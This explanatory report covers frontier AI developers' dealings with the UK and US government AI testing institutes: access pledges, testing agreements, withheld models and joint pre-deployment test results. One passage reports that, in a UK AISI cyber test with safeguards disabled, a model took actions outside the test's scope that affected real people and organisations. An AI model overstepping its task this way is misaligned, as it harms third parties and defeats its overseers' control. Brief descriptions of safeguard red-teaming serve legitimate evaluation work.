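# What frontier AI developers asked of government AI testing institutes

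## The two institutes and what companies could ask of them

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are small government bodies that test the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone mount a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. Both began in the autumn of 2023 under the name AI Safety Institute. Much of their work is pre-deployment evaluation, which means testing a model's dangerous abilities and safeguards before its developer releases it to the public.

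Neither institute is a regulator. Before release, a developer holds the only copies of its model, so government testers can examine it early only if the developer gives them access. This gives a large say to the frontier developers, the handful of companies that build the most capable general-purpose models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, Meta and xAI. Since 2023, such companies have told the two governments when testers should get access, what the tests should cover, who should run and pay for them, and what should happen when a model does badly. They have also signed agreements and handed over models, or declined to, so their requests can be compared with their conduct.

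### Origins, status and names

The Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* traces the British institute to a government team called first the Foundation Model Taskforce and then the Frontier AI Taskforce. In *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, Michelle Donelan (2023), then technology secretary, wrote to a House of Lords committee that Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had announced the new institute on October 26, 2023. It opened on November 2, and the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* listed Google DeepMind and the United States among its partners. The institute is a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, according to the IET's *The AI Safety Institute to open US office*. The Center for AI Safety noted at the founding that the institute would neither regulate nor make government policy. Government Business'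 *UK launches AI Safety Institute* described a wide initial remit to test AI before and after release for risks ranging from bias and misinformation to unlikely but extreme dangers.

The American institute (US AISI, until it was renamed in 2025) followed President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 30, 2023, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). The Department of Commerce placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an agency that works on measurement and standards and does not regulate industry. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, a notice of August 2024, describes the institute's task as developing tests, evaluations and guidelines. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but the institute continued. No act of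 Parliament or Congress created either institute, which is one reason ministers and cabinet secretaries have found them easy to reshape.

Britain renamed its institute first. At the Munich Security Conference on February 14, 2025, Donelan's successor, Peter Kyle, announced that "Safety" would become "Security". Kyle (2025) told the chair of a House of Commons committee that the new name better fitted the institute's focus on serious risks with security implications, including chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety* reported that the government also said the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The government thus dropped part of what it had promised to examine in 2023.

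In the United States, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced on June 3, 2025 that US AISI would become CAISI and concentrate on "demonstrable risks". Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) quoted his examples, which were cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. NIST (2025) confirmed that the institute remained part of the standards agency, and FedScoop judged that its primary role was more or less unchanged.

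The American institute got its third name in the autumn of 2026. On September 29, Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence" or "SI", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Some agencies had still not done so in December, as Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. NIST's web page for the institute is now headed *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The name changed within two weeks of the order, since Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) used the new one on October 12. An Associated Press report carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), used it in November. Most of the institute's agreements and published assessments predate the change, and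 CAISI remains the more familiar name.

That web page also lists duties that a tester would not ordinarily have. CAISI is industry's main point of contact in the US government for testing, and NIST assigns it to guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. The same small staff therefore tests the companies' products and represents their interests abroad.

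### What testers need, and what a government can add

A pre-deployment evaluation covers a model's abilities and its safeguards. Evaluators test whether the model can, for example, find and exploit a software flaw or guide an untrained person through growing a pathogen. Safeguards are the measures a developer adds to stop customers from using such abilities. Developers train a model to refuse certain requests, filter questions and answers, and watch accounts for suspicious patterns. A highly capable model may still be reasonably safe to release if its safeguards are hard to get round.

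To measure ability, testers ask the model questions whose answers experts know, or set it practical tasks such as breaking into a simulated computer network. In an uplift study, one group attempts a task with the model's help and another uses ordinary tools such as a search engine; the difference in their success is the uplift. Methods for measuring uplift are far from settled, and NIST is taking public comments on a draft guide until February 2027. To test safeguards, testers try to get forbidden answers from the model and record how much skill and time it takes.

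How much testers can learn depends on the access a developer grants. If they receive only the product that customers will use, the model will refuse many of their questions, and they cannot tell from a refusal whether the model could have answered. This matters because someone may later find a way past the refusals, or steal the model and remove them, so testers sometimes ask for a version with reduced safeguards. Testers also need time. An uplift study with human participants can take weeks, and testers often have to try many prompts and software tools before a model performs at its best, so a hurried test is likely to understate what it can do. Very early access has a drawback, since the developer may keep training the model and release something different from what the testers saw.

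Open-weight models are an exception because anyone can download their trained parameters. An institute can test them without the developer's consent, though usually only after they are public. CAISI evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026, according to NIST's news pages.

Developers run most of these tests themselves, and some hire outside specialists. The main argument for adding a government tester is that governments have secret knowledge that companies lack. The United States classifies information about the design of nuclear weapons, so a company may have no lawful way to check whether its model's answers on the subject are correct. Intelligence agencies know of unpublished software flaws and attack methods. They may also know at which steps real weapons programs have failed, and so where a model's help would matter most.

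It is less clear how much of this knowledge reaches the institutes. UK AISI works with the defence ministry's laboratory and the National Cyber Security Centre, according to eWeek. CAISI coordinates with the defense and energy departments and the intelligence agencies, but NIST specifies that the evaluations it leads are unclassified. In June 2026, Trump set up a voluntary federal review of advanced models with Executive Order 14409 (Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026). The order lets the director of the National Security Agency decide which models count as advanced in cyber ability. In the United States, then, the best argument for government testing does not automatically support testing by CAISI.

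### One model under three sets of rules

Suppose a company, Alder, plans to release a model called Heron on March 1. Government testers examine Heron in February and find two faults. First, Heron can write working attack code against the control systems of water plants when its safeguards are reduced. Second, a tester can bypass the full safeguards and get the same code in about four hours.

Under the first set of rules, Alder has signed a testing agreement, a memorandum of understanding under which a developer gives an institute access to its models. Such agreements are not legally binding. Alder gave the testers Heron on February 10, less than three weeks before the March 1 launch date. It could legally have waited until February 25 or not shared Heron with the testers at all. The testers send their findings to Alder, which may then repair the safeguards, postpone the launch or release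 Heron unchanged on March 1. The agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI signed with US AISI in August 2024 are voluntary agreements of this kind.

Now suppose that a statute requires developers to submit any model of Heron's class thirty days before release. Alder must hand Heron over by January 30 or pay a fine. The testers have a month and find the same faults, but the statute does not make release depend on the result. This is still an advisory evaluation, meaning a test whose result the government can only report or use to make recommendations. Alder may still release Heron on March 1, but officials could warn the water companies or the public, and a court hearing a later claim for damages might well ask why Alder had ignored the finding.

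The third set of rules adds blocking power, the legal authority to stop, delay or reverse a model's release. The government can now order Alder to hold Heron back until the safeguards withstand far more than four hours of attack. Somebody has to decide how much more, how long the hold may last and where Alder can appeal. A mistaken test result can now cost a company months of sales. And if Heron were an open-weight model that people had already downloaded, an order to reverse its release would achieve little, because they would keep their copies.

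A legislature can enact a duty to be tested without a power to block, or the power without the duty. If it enacted only the duty, officials would know about the attack code but could not keep it off the market. Officials who had only the power to block might not learn of the code in time unless Alder told them. A company that calls for "mandatory testing" has therefore not yet taken a position on the power to block, which would burden it more.

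An Associated Press report published by ABC News drew a comparison with car safety, where the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration crash-tests cars, analyzes the data, shares it with the public and sets national standards. The parallel is imperfect because regulators can buy a car from a dealer, but nobody can buy an unreleased model. Car regulation is still the fuller arrangement, since the agency's standards are binding and CAISI cannot require anything of a developer.

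### What the requests would settle

Access is the first thing a company can bargain over, and the specific terms matter more than the promise of access. By the time CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in 2026, it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, according to MeriTalk. That total doesn't show how early the testers got access or whether they had a version with reduced safeguards.

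It is unclear whether CAISI can do the job. It has $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the British institute's budget, and no permanent head, ABC News reported in November 2026. A company can ask for more money for the testers, or for a statute to protect the institute from the next change of government, without committing itself to accept any test's findings.

A national-security scope limits testing to risks such as cyberattack and biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and leaves out harms such as bias or damage to consumers. Both governments moved toward this scope in 2025. It draws on what governments know best, and it also spares developers official scrutiny of the harms that ordinary users are more likely to encounter.

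Companies can also have views on who does the testing, such as a civilian institute, a security agency or an evaluator independent of both the developer and the government, and on whether the results go to the developer alone, to officials or to the public. These matters were unsettled in the United States at the end of 2026. According to ABC News, CAISI had stopped publishing its research, and members of Congress had begun asking why in August. Two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics feared that findings would be softened to suit the industry, while others thought that closeness to the president might bring the institute more influence and money.

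The last matter is force, which distinguishes Heron's three sets of rules. In the United States, force is tied to preemption, in which a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. States have passed their own AI laws, and Trump's order of December 11, 2025, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), targeted them. But an executive order cannot simply cancel a state law, and full preemption would take an act of Congress. So a company may offer to accept federal testing if Congress removes state requirements. Whether such an offer would add to the company's obligations depends on which state rules would be removed and how much force the federal test would have.

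### Timeline

- October 26, 2023: Rishi Sunak announces a British AI Safety Institute.
- October 30, 2023: President Biden signs Executive Order 14110, which leads to the founding of US AISI.
- November 2, 2023: The British institute opens.
- August 29, 2024: US AISI announces testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.
- February 14, 2025: Peter Kyle renames the British body the AI Security Institute.
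- June 3, 2025: Howard Lutnick announces that US AISI will become CAISI.
- December 11, 2025: President Trump signs an order on a national AI framework and state AI laws.
- June 2, 2026: Trump signs Executive Order 14409, on voluntary federal review of advanced models.
- September 29, 2026: Trump orders agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence", and CAISI has a new official name within two weeks.
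- November 8, 2026: The Associated Press reports that CAISI officials have been asked to answer informally to a White House office.

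## The 2023 pledge of early access to the UK, and what was delivered

AI developers promised the UK government access to their models almost five months before it had an institute to test them. On June 12, 2023, Rishi Sunak said at London Tech Week that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had committed to give "early or priority access to models for research and safety purposes". He said the access would help the government build better evaluations and understand the good and harm the models could do (*PM London Tech Week speech*, 2023). He also put £100 million into the taskforce that became UK AISI that autumn.

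### The wording of the pledge

"Early or priority access" was Sunak's summary of what three companies had offered, and he gave no terms. "Early" access would normally mean access before release, but "priority" access might mean only being among the first to get a model once it was on sale, and the word "or" let a company provide either. Sunak did not say whether "models" meant every new release or only the most capable ones, how many days testers would have, whether they would get a version with reduced safeguards, or what would happen if a model did badly. A week later, The Next Web's *UK's 'early access' to OpenAI and DeepMind models is a double-edged sword* (2023) noted that it was still unclear what the companies had pledged to share.

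Sunak had a chance to settle these terms in November, when he hosted a summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. On the second day the UK government, as chair, published a statement titled *Safety Testing* (2023). It lists ten governments, the European Union and ten companies: Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. All of them "recognised the importance" of collaborating on tests of the next generation of models.

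The statement is clearer about timing than the June pledge. It says external tests "should be conducted before and after those models are deployed" and should address national security, public safety and serious harm to society. But it does not require companies to hand a model to anyone. It says developers have a responsibility to devise and run their own safety tests and to fix the problems they find. Governments have a growing role in "seeing that external evaluations are undertaken", but only for models "developed within their countries".

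That last qualification matters for Britain because OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies, so under the statement the US government had the leading role in testing their models. Britain had a weaker claim, as a country where the models were in use. The statement preserved the right of such countries to protect their citizens, and governments planned to share test results with them where they could do so safely. Of the three companies in the June pledge, only Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, could plausibly be called British.

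Sunak described the outcome in much stronger terms. In the *Prime Minister's speech at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), he announced a "landmark agreement" between governments and companies on "testing the safety of new AI models before they are released", and welcomed the companies' agreement to "deepen the privileged access that the UK has to their models". The statement on testing does not mention privileged access. Someone who read only the speech would reasonably conclude that ten companies had agreed to let Britain test their new models before launch.

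The UK government's announcement, *World leaders, top AI companies set out plan for safety testing* (2023), included comments from two of the companies. Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, was excited about the new institute and called for a collective effort on safety tests. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, expected it to play an important role in "promoting independent evaluations across the spectrum of risks" and looked forward to "partnering closely". Neither mentioned giving the institute a model before release. The most sceptical comment came from Richard Marles, Australia's deputy prime minister, who said that voluntary commitments "will not be meaningful without more accountability".

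### Disputes over delivery in 2024 and 2025

The companies made the first public complaint. In February 2024 the Financial Times reported that developers in the British tests wanted the institute to work faster, according to Gale (2024) in *AI firms 'want clarity from UK over tests'*. The developers also wanted to know how long the tests would take and what would happen if the institute found a fault.

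These were sensible things to ask, because developers plan launches around one another, and a test with no end date could delay a release or produce its results after the model was on sale. MSPoweruser's *Tech giants like Microsoft, OpenAI want clearer rules for AI models* quotes the government's reply that it would share findings with developers "as appropriate". Where it found risks, the government said, "we would expect them to take any relevant action ahead of launching". The reply describes an advisory evaluation, and officials did not define "relevant action" or say who would judge whether a developer had taken it.

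Google DeepMind told the newspaper that it was working with the institute on robust evaluations and industry best practice. OpenAI and Meta declined to comment. Digital Watch's *Major tech companies urging UK to expedite AI safety tests* reported that the institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, defended the tests by pointing to what the companies had agreed. Three months after Bletchley, the institute regarded testing as a settled commitment, but the companies that had supposedly made it were still asking about the basic terms.

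In the spring, Politico found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not shared their models with UK AISI before deployment, and that only Google DeepMind had, according to the AI Safety Newsletter. Anthropic had released Claude 3, then the most powerful publicly available language model, without giving the institute any chance to test it first. Asked about this, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark replied, "Pre-deployment testing is a nice idea but very difficult to implement."

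Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs and a former British deputy prime minister, raised a different objection. He told Politico that companies could not be "jumping through hoops in each and every single different jurisdiction", and added that Meta's principal relationship was with the American institute. Better procedures might have resolved Clark's difficulty but not Clegg's, because he was questioning whether Britain should expect its own tests of American models at all. The Bletchley statement gave his position some support, since it divided the work by country of development.

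It is harder to judge how far to trust the Politico report, which relied partly on unnamed people. Developers and testers usually keep work on unreleased models confidential, so the public may not have known of every test. One participant in an online discussion of the report wrote that people at the institute and at a developer had privately called it wrong, and that Google DeepMind was not alone in sharing models early, but this is hearsay. Clark, however, spoke on the record, and his answer reads as an explanation of why Anthropic had not shared its models early.

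UK AISI's publications do not resolve the disagreement. In May 2024, its *Fourth progress report* announced its first technical results, which came from an April exercise on models that were already public. The tests covered cyberattack, chemistry and biology, the strength of safeguards, and the models' ability to act autonomously. The institute had by then grown to just over 30 technical staff, which gives some support to the companies' concern about speed.

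The first pre-release test that a developer publicly confirmed in detail came in June 2024, a few months after the release of Claude 3. When Anthropic launched Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it announced that UK AISI had finished testing the model before release and had shared the results with its partner, the American institute, MeriTalk reported. Anthropic had overcome the difficulties Clark had in mind, whatever they were, for at least one model. Its announcement didn't give the length of the test or the version of the model that the institute received, so it is evidence that the institute had early access but doesn't show how deep that access was.

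Testing then became fairly routine. Hersey (2024) reports in *UK AI Safety Institute tests 16 models in first year* that UK AISI examined 16 models in that period, including one from OpenAI. Officials attributed the cooperation of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic to the institute being "world leading". The total is little help in judging the 2023 pledge, because it does not separate models the institute had access to before release from those it could have bought access to afterward.

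Google DeepMind had the best record in the Politico report, but in August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organized by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused it of breaking a promise made after the 2023 pledge. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies had signed voluntary safety commitments, which included being open about their risk assessments and about any part that governments played in them. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 but did not publish a first summary of its safety tests until some weeks later.

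Google answered that it was honoring its commitments and that UK AISI was among the outside testers of its models. This addressed only part of the complaint, which was mainly about what the public had been able to read and when. Early access for testers and public reporting are separate promises that are easily confused, and a company can keep either one without the other. The 2023 pledge was about access, so late publication by itself would not breach it.

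### The model withheld in September 2026

By the summer of 2026 the institute could get quite deep access to some models. In a July test it set Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) says that the cyber safeguards used on the company's general-release models were switched off. In nine of 43 runs the model took actions outside the scope of the test that affected real people and organizations. The institute made this public on August 4. Mythos 5 had already launched by the time of the test, so the test does not show that the institute had early access. But it let British officials see abilities that would have been obscured in Fable 5, the version on general sale.

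Anthropic launched the successor on September 1. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different levels of safeguards. Anyone could use Fable 5.1, but only approved users could use Mythos 5.1, which had safeguards adapted for work in cybersecurity and the life sciences.

The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had declined to submit Mythos 5.1 to the UK AI Security Institute while giving American testing bodies access (Kelly, 2026, *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*). Anthropic had announced that the model was available only to a set of US organizations, and that it was coordinating with the US government to extend access to more domestic and international partners "as quickly as possible". The Cabinet Office did not complain in public. It told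 reporters that the institute "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic" (Jones, 2026, *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute*).

The institute lost time and depth in its testing. It could have signed up for Fable 5.1 on launch day and examined the same underlying model, but customers would already have had the model, and Fable's safeguards would have blocked many of the questions that matter most to a cyber tester.

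Both Kelly and Jones presented this as the first time Anthropic had released a model without the institute's prior involvement. The release of Claude 3 appears to contradict that, though it may be true of the period after June 2024, when Anthropic began to confirm such tests. Jones also noted that in the same week UK AISI had tested another American model, OpenAI's Astra, which came out on September 3 and which OpenAI itself placed at a "critical" level of cyber capability.

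A likely explanation appeared on September 24, when Politico reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with UK AISI until the US government had tested them. According to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026), the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, and a British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day. A senior administration official told Politico that the White House made the request "because they're American companies". The White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before partners received the models. Presumably officials feared that a model good at finding software flaws would find some in US government networks, and wanted to fix those first.

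Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and OpenAI declined to comment to Bloomberg. Neither company immediately responded to Reuters, according to *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026), a Reuters story published by Deccan Chronicle. The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged that the institute had not had access to Anthropic's model.

The public record leaves some doubt about whether the White House request was the cause. Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 more than three weeks before the request became known, and the reports do not give its date. Politico suggested only that Anthropic appeared to have agreed to it. The official called US-first review the administration's policy for "every new frontier model", which would cover Astra as well as Mythos 5.1. American testers may have finished with Astra before the British started, or OpenAI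 may have understood the policy differently. UK AISI's embarrassing report on Mythos 5 came out four weeks before the launch of Mythos 5.1 and could be connected to it, but the White House request is the simpler explanation.

In June the US government had temporarily restricted exports of Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which in effect barred foreign users from both. After that, Anthropic would have had good reason to treat a request about foreign testers as close to an instruction, though it could in principle have refused.

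The evidence is less certain for the next models, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, which launched on September 22. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reported that the British institute would not get to test them, and counted this as Anthropic's second refusal in a month. However, the article relied on Politico's report of the request, and neither company had confirmed to Kelly that it had complied. The claim has no support comparable to that for Mythos 5.1, which comes from Anthropic's own description of who could use the model and de Zoete's acknowledgment.

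On October 11 the Telegraph reported that the Trump administration had dropped its request, and that American developers could again give Britain early access without falling out with the White House. OpenAI, Anthropic and Trump's representatives did not immediately respond to Reuters, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). The change followed private lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister, and covered unreleased models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, according to Butcher's *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (2026).

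Butcher called this a restoration of access, which goes a little further than the evidence. The administration had withdrawn an objection, and each developer still had to decide whether to send a model, when, and in what form. Relations between Anthropic and the institute had certainly not collapsed, since each published its own investigation of the July incident on October 23. But those investigations concerned Mythos 5, which the institute had received before the trouble started, so they do not establish that the institute was again seeing Anthropic's models before release.

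### Plans for a binding British law

Labour came to power in July 2024 with a manifesto promise of binding regulation for the handful of companies that develop the most powerful models. The legislation would have given UK AISI a basis in statute. Hersey reported in November 2024 that officials wanted to work with more companies than the few that had volunteered, and expected the legislation to make that easier.

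By October 2026 the government's proposals had changed direction. Butcher wrote that Narayan was preparing to warn in a speech that frontier developers could not be left to regulate themselves, but that the measures he planned to announce were amendments to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. These would tighten the rules under which companies that run critical national infrastructure, such as power companies, report AI-related security breaches. They would not require developers such as OpenAI to submit models for testing.

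The Labour MP Alex Sobel proposed a separate bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, that went much further than testing. According to Jones, it would ban building superintelligent AI in Britain and require ministers to monitor and limit systems that might lead to it. It was a private member's bill, and these rarely become law without government support.

Developers' recorded comments on British testing are mostly about how it would work, and only indirectly about whether it should be compulsory. Still, they show what companies would want from a statute and what they would resist. In February 2024, developers asked how long testing would take and what its consequences would be. A statute like the thirty-day rule in the Heron example would answer both questions, and a developer might well prefer it to an open-ended expectation of "relevant action".

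Clegg's complaint about separate jurisdictions would be stronger if testing were compulsory, because a company that found British tests burdensome could no longer put its American relationship first. Amodei supported independent evaluations in 2023 but did not endorse a legal duty. Clark's remark about difficulty should not be read as endorsing one either, since it could be an argument against compulsion or for giving testers more staff.

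A British law would also have been hard to apply to the one clear case of withholding. Parliament can set conditions for selling a model in Britain, but Anthropic was not offering Mythos 5.1 to British organizations, so a duty tied to sale or use in the country would not have applied. Parliament could try to require any developer with British customers to submit its most capable models, wherever it offers them. An American company might then have to choose between obeying the British statute and complying with a request or an export ban from its own government. Few would obey the statute if losing the British market would hurt them less than defying their own government.

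### A broken promise or a pledge too vague to break

The case that the companies broke a promise rests on what the public heard. Sunak spoke at Bletchley of testing new models before release, in front of the companies concerned, and Hassabis and Amodei lent their names to the announcement. Hogarth later relied on the agreement. It is fair to hold a company to a prime minister's description of its commitment if the company allows that description and enjoys the credit. By that standard, Anthropic fell short with Claude 3, and OpenAI probably did too in the months when it reportedly gave the institute nothing before release.

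The wording of the texts supports the companies. It is hard to think of anything short of refusing the institute all access that would clearly have breached the June pledge. A developer that gave testers an account ahead of other customers had provided "priority access", even if the model was already public. The Bletchley statement set out what should happen but did not make any company responsible for it. The charge is weakest against Meta, which was not one of the three companies in the June pledge and said openly that it preferred to deal with the Americans.

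On balance, the pledge was too vague for the companies to have broken it in the strict sense, which is a defense of them but also a criticism of the people who made it. Sunak got an announcement, and the developers kept control over what they would hand over and when. A promise of, for example, ten working days with every flagship model, with safeguards reduced, would have let anyone check whether a company had kept its word. The companies' questions in February 2024 suggest that no such terms existed even in private.

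Although the pledge was vague, Anthropic and OpenAI both later gave UK AISI models that no law obliged them to share, and the institute tested one of Anthropic's closely enough to cause the company real embarrassment. Mythos 5.1 fits neither reading well, because the pressure to withhold it apparently came from the US government. The Bletchley statement had left the external testing of American models to that government, and it did not specify whether Britain would get access only after the US did.

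## The 2024 agreements to give the US institute early access

The Bletchley statement left the testing of American models largely to the US government. Almost ten months later, on August 29, 2024, US AISI announced that it had signed the government's first written agreements for that testing, separate memoranda of understanding with OpenAI and Anthropic.

### What the companies agreed to

Each memorandum gave the institute access to "major new models" before and after their public release, according to NIST. The institute and the companies would also jointly research how to measure a model's abilities and risks, and how to reduce those risks. US AISI planned to work closely with UK AISI in suggesting safety improvements to the companies.

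This was a firmer promise than the "early or priority access" that Sunak had announced, because it specified access before release. But the announcement did not define a "major" model, so a company might decide that an upgrade was too small to send, and it set no minimum testing period.

The announcement also did not mention any duty to wait for test results or act on them. The memoranda had no legal force in any case. In *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, Jackson (2024) contrasted them with a bill then before the California legislature, which would have penalized companies that violated it.

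The institute did not publish the text of the memoranda. In GZERO Media's *The Feds vs. California*, Dean Ball, a research fellow at the libertarian Mercatus Center, complained that outsiders did not know how much access the government would get, or whether officials could ask a company to delay a release. He thought such private arrangements were a troubling way to make policy. He worried that officials might have obtained more influence than they had announced. Someone who wanted strict rules could equally worry that officials had obtained less, and neither could check without the texts.

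### Why the companies volunteered

OpenAI was under political pressure that summer. In July, five US senators wrote to ask the company how it treated whistleblowers and whether outside experts could test its systems before release. Their ninth question was whether OpenAI would commit to letting US agencies test its next foundation model before deployment.

OpenAI's reply, as NDTV reported it, repeated the company's promise to spend 20% of its computing resources on safety research. It also said OpenAI would mostly stop enforcing agreements that barred current and former employees from criticizing it. Sam Altman, the chief executive, then wrote on X that his team "has been working with" US AISI on an agreement to provide early access to the next model. His wording suggests that the talks had already made some progress, so the senators may have hurried the agreement but probably did not cause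 it.

When the memoranda came out, the executives mostly talked about expertise. Jack Clark of Anthropic told Jackson that the institute's wide expertise would help test Anthropic's models rigorously before widespread deployment. He also wrote that third-party testing was "a really important part of the AI ecosystem", and said the new work followed from the British test of Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June. A few months earlier, he had called pre-deployment testing very difficult to implement.

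Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told Jackson that he wanted to work with the institute "to inform safety best practices and standards". He also hoped the collaboration would give other countries a framework to build on.

Both companies gave fuller reasons a year later, when they had some results to cite. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) credits the two governments with national-security expertise, and says that outside analysis catches problems the company might miss and builds trust in its products. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) mentions intelligence analysis and threat modeling (studying how a real attacker would proceed). These reasons are believable because the companies could not easily hire such expertise elsewhere, though a company would be expected to give them whatever its motives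 were.

Altman gave a different kind of reason, writing on X that "for many reasons" it was important for testing to happen "at the national level". California's Assembly had passed SB 1047 the day before the announcement, and its Senate approved the bill the day of the announcement. The bill would have required developers of the most powerful models to adopt safety protocols against critical harms, with the state's attorney general among the enforcers. Altman did not mention California, but GZERO Media and Jackson both took his post as a criticism of the bill.

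They were almost certainly right about his opinion, because OpenAI had stated it publicly eight days earlier. In a letter to State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, OpenAI (2024) argued that the federal government should regulate frontier models. Kwon wrote that agencies with the relevant expertise, including US AISI, should handle chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. He added that if states competed with the federal government for staff, they would spread a small pool of experts more thinly. OpenAI was content to leave matters such as deepfakes and bias in hiring to the states.

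It is harder to say whether this preference led OpenAI to sign. Giving the institute early access to its models made it easier to argue that the federal government was already dealing with the problem, and the timing was convenient for OpenAI. But no executive described the agreement as a way to defeat the bill, and OpenAI was not yet openly offering to undergo federal testing in exchange for relief from state laws, as it later did.

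The explanation also doesn't fit Anthropic well, because Anthropic had said that the benefits of SB 1047 probably outweighed its costs, yet it signed the same kind of agreement on the same day. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill at the end of September, and both companies kept giving models to the institute. If the memoranda had served only to stop SB 1047, the companies would have had less reason to continue after the veto, although other states could still pass their own laws.

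OpenAI and Anthropic were also among the 16 companies that had signed voluntary safety commitments with the Biden administration by August 2024, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*. NIST presented the new evaluations as building on those commitments, and OpenAI's letter to Wiener cited them as evidence that federal policy was making progress. But the commitments can explain only part of the decision to give early access, since the institute had announced agreements with just two of the 16 companies. FedScoop judged that the memoranda went further than the commitments because they let the government review the models itself.

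Some commentators suspected that OpenAI wanted to influence the rules. TechRadar's *Will OpenAI sharing future AI models early with the government* asked in its headline whether the arrangement would "just let it write the rules". The article also considered whether OpenAI was trying to regain public trust after losing the leaders of the safety group to which it had first promised the 20% of computing resources.

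The suspicion about influence has some basis. US AISI's job was to write tests and guidelines that a future law might well adopt, and a company that did joint research with the institute could expect it to consider the company's views when drafting them. Kwon's wish to "inform" standards could reflect a desire for influence, but it could equally reflect a desire for technically sound standards.

Brian Albrecht, chief economist at the International Center for Law & Economics, told GZERO Media that sharing models was "a very standard response to expected regulation", and that it was hard to know how voluntary such steps ever were.

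The evidence that OpenAI had a political motive is fairly strong, because the company was campaigning for federal oversight in the same month. Anthropic's stated reason, access to government expertise, is easier to accept, because the company had already been through one British test and was not opposing the state bill.

### The joint tests of late 2024

US AISI and UK AISI tested an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet before Anthropic released it on October 22, 2024, and OpenAI's o1 before its release on December 5. Both times they shared their findings with the developer before launch. They published summaries four weeks after Sonnet's release and 13 days after o1's.

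NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* covers biology, cyberattack, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model* covers the same subjects except safeguards. Both give the length of the institutes' access only as "a limited period".

The institutes ran separate tests and compared each model with several that were already public. The main scores were:

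| Test | Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Best comparison model | o1 | Best comparison model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US AISI: 40 public cyber challenges solved | 32.5% | 35% | 45% | 35% |
| UK AISI: "apprentice"-level cyber challenges solved | 36% | 29% | 36% | 46% |
| US AISI: improving an AI model (100% = best human result) | 57% | 48% | 48% | 49% |
| UK AISI: software engineering tasks | 66% | 64% | 50% | 67% |
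| UK AISI: general reasoning tasks | 47% | 35% | 57% | 58% |

Neither model was a dramatic advance in dangerous ability. The clearest new finding was that o1 solved three cryptography challenges that no other model had solved. In biology, both models did about as well as earlier ones on multiple-choice research questions. Sonnet mostly scored well below human experts, but it sometimes beat them when US AISI gave it specialist biology software. UK AISI did not publish its biology findings for either model.

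The scores are less reliable than they look, because the same models scored differently in the two tests. The institutes compared o1 with four models that had also been in the Sonnet test, where none of the four scored above 36% on the apprentice-level cyber challenges. A month later, the best of them scored 46%. On the task of improving an AI model, Sonnet's score fell from 57% to at most 49%. The institutes may have changed the tasks, the software tools around the models or the number of attempts. A shift of eight or ten points for an unchanged model would matter a great deal if a government ever made release depend on passing such a test.

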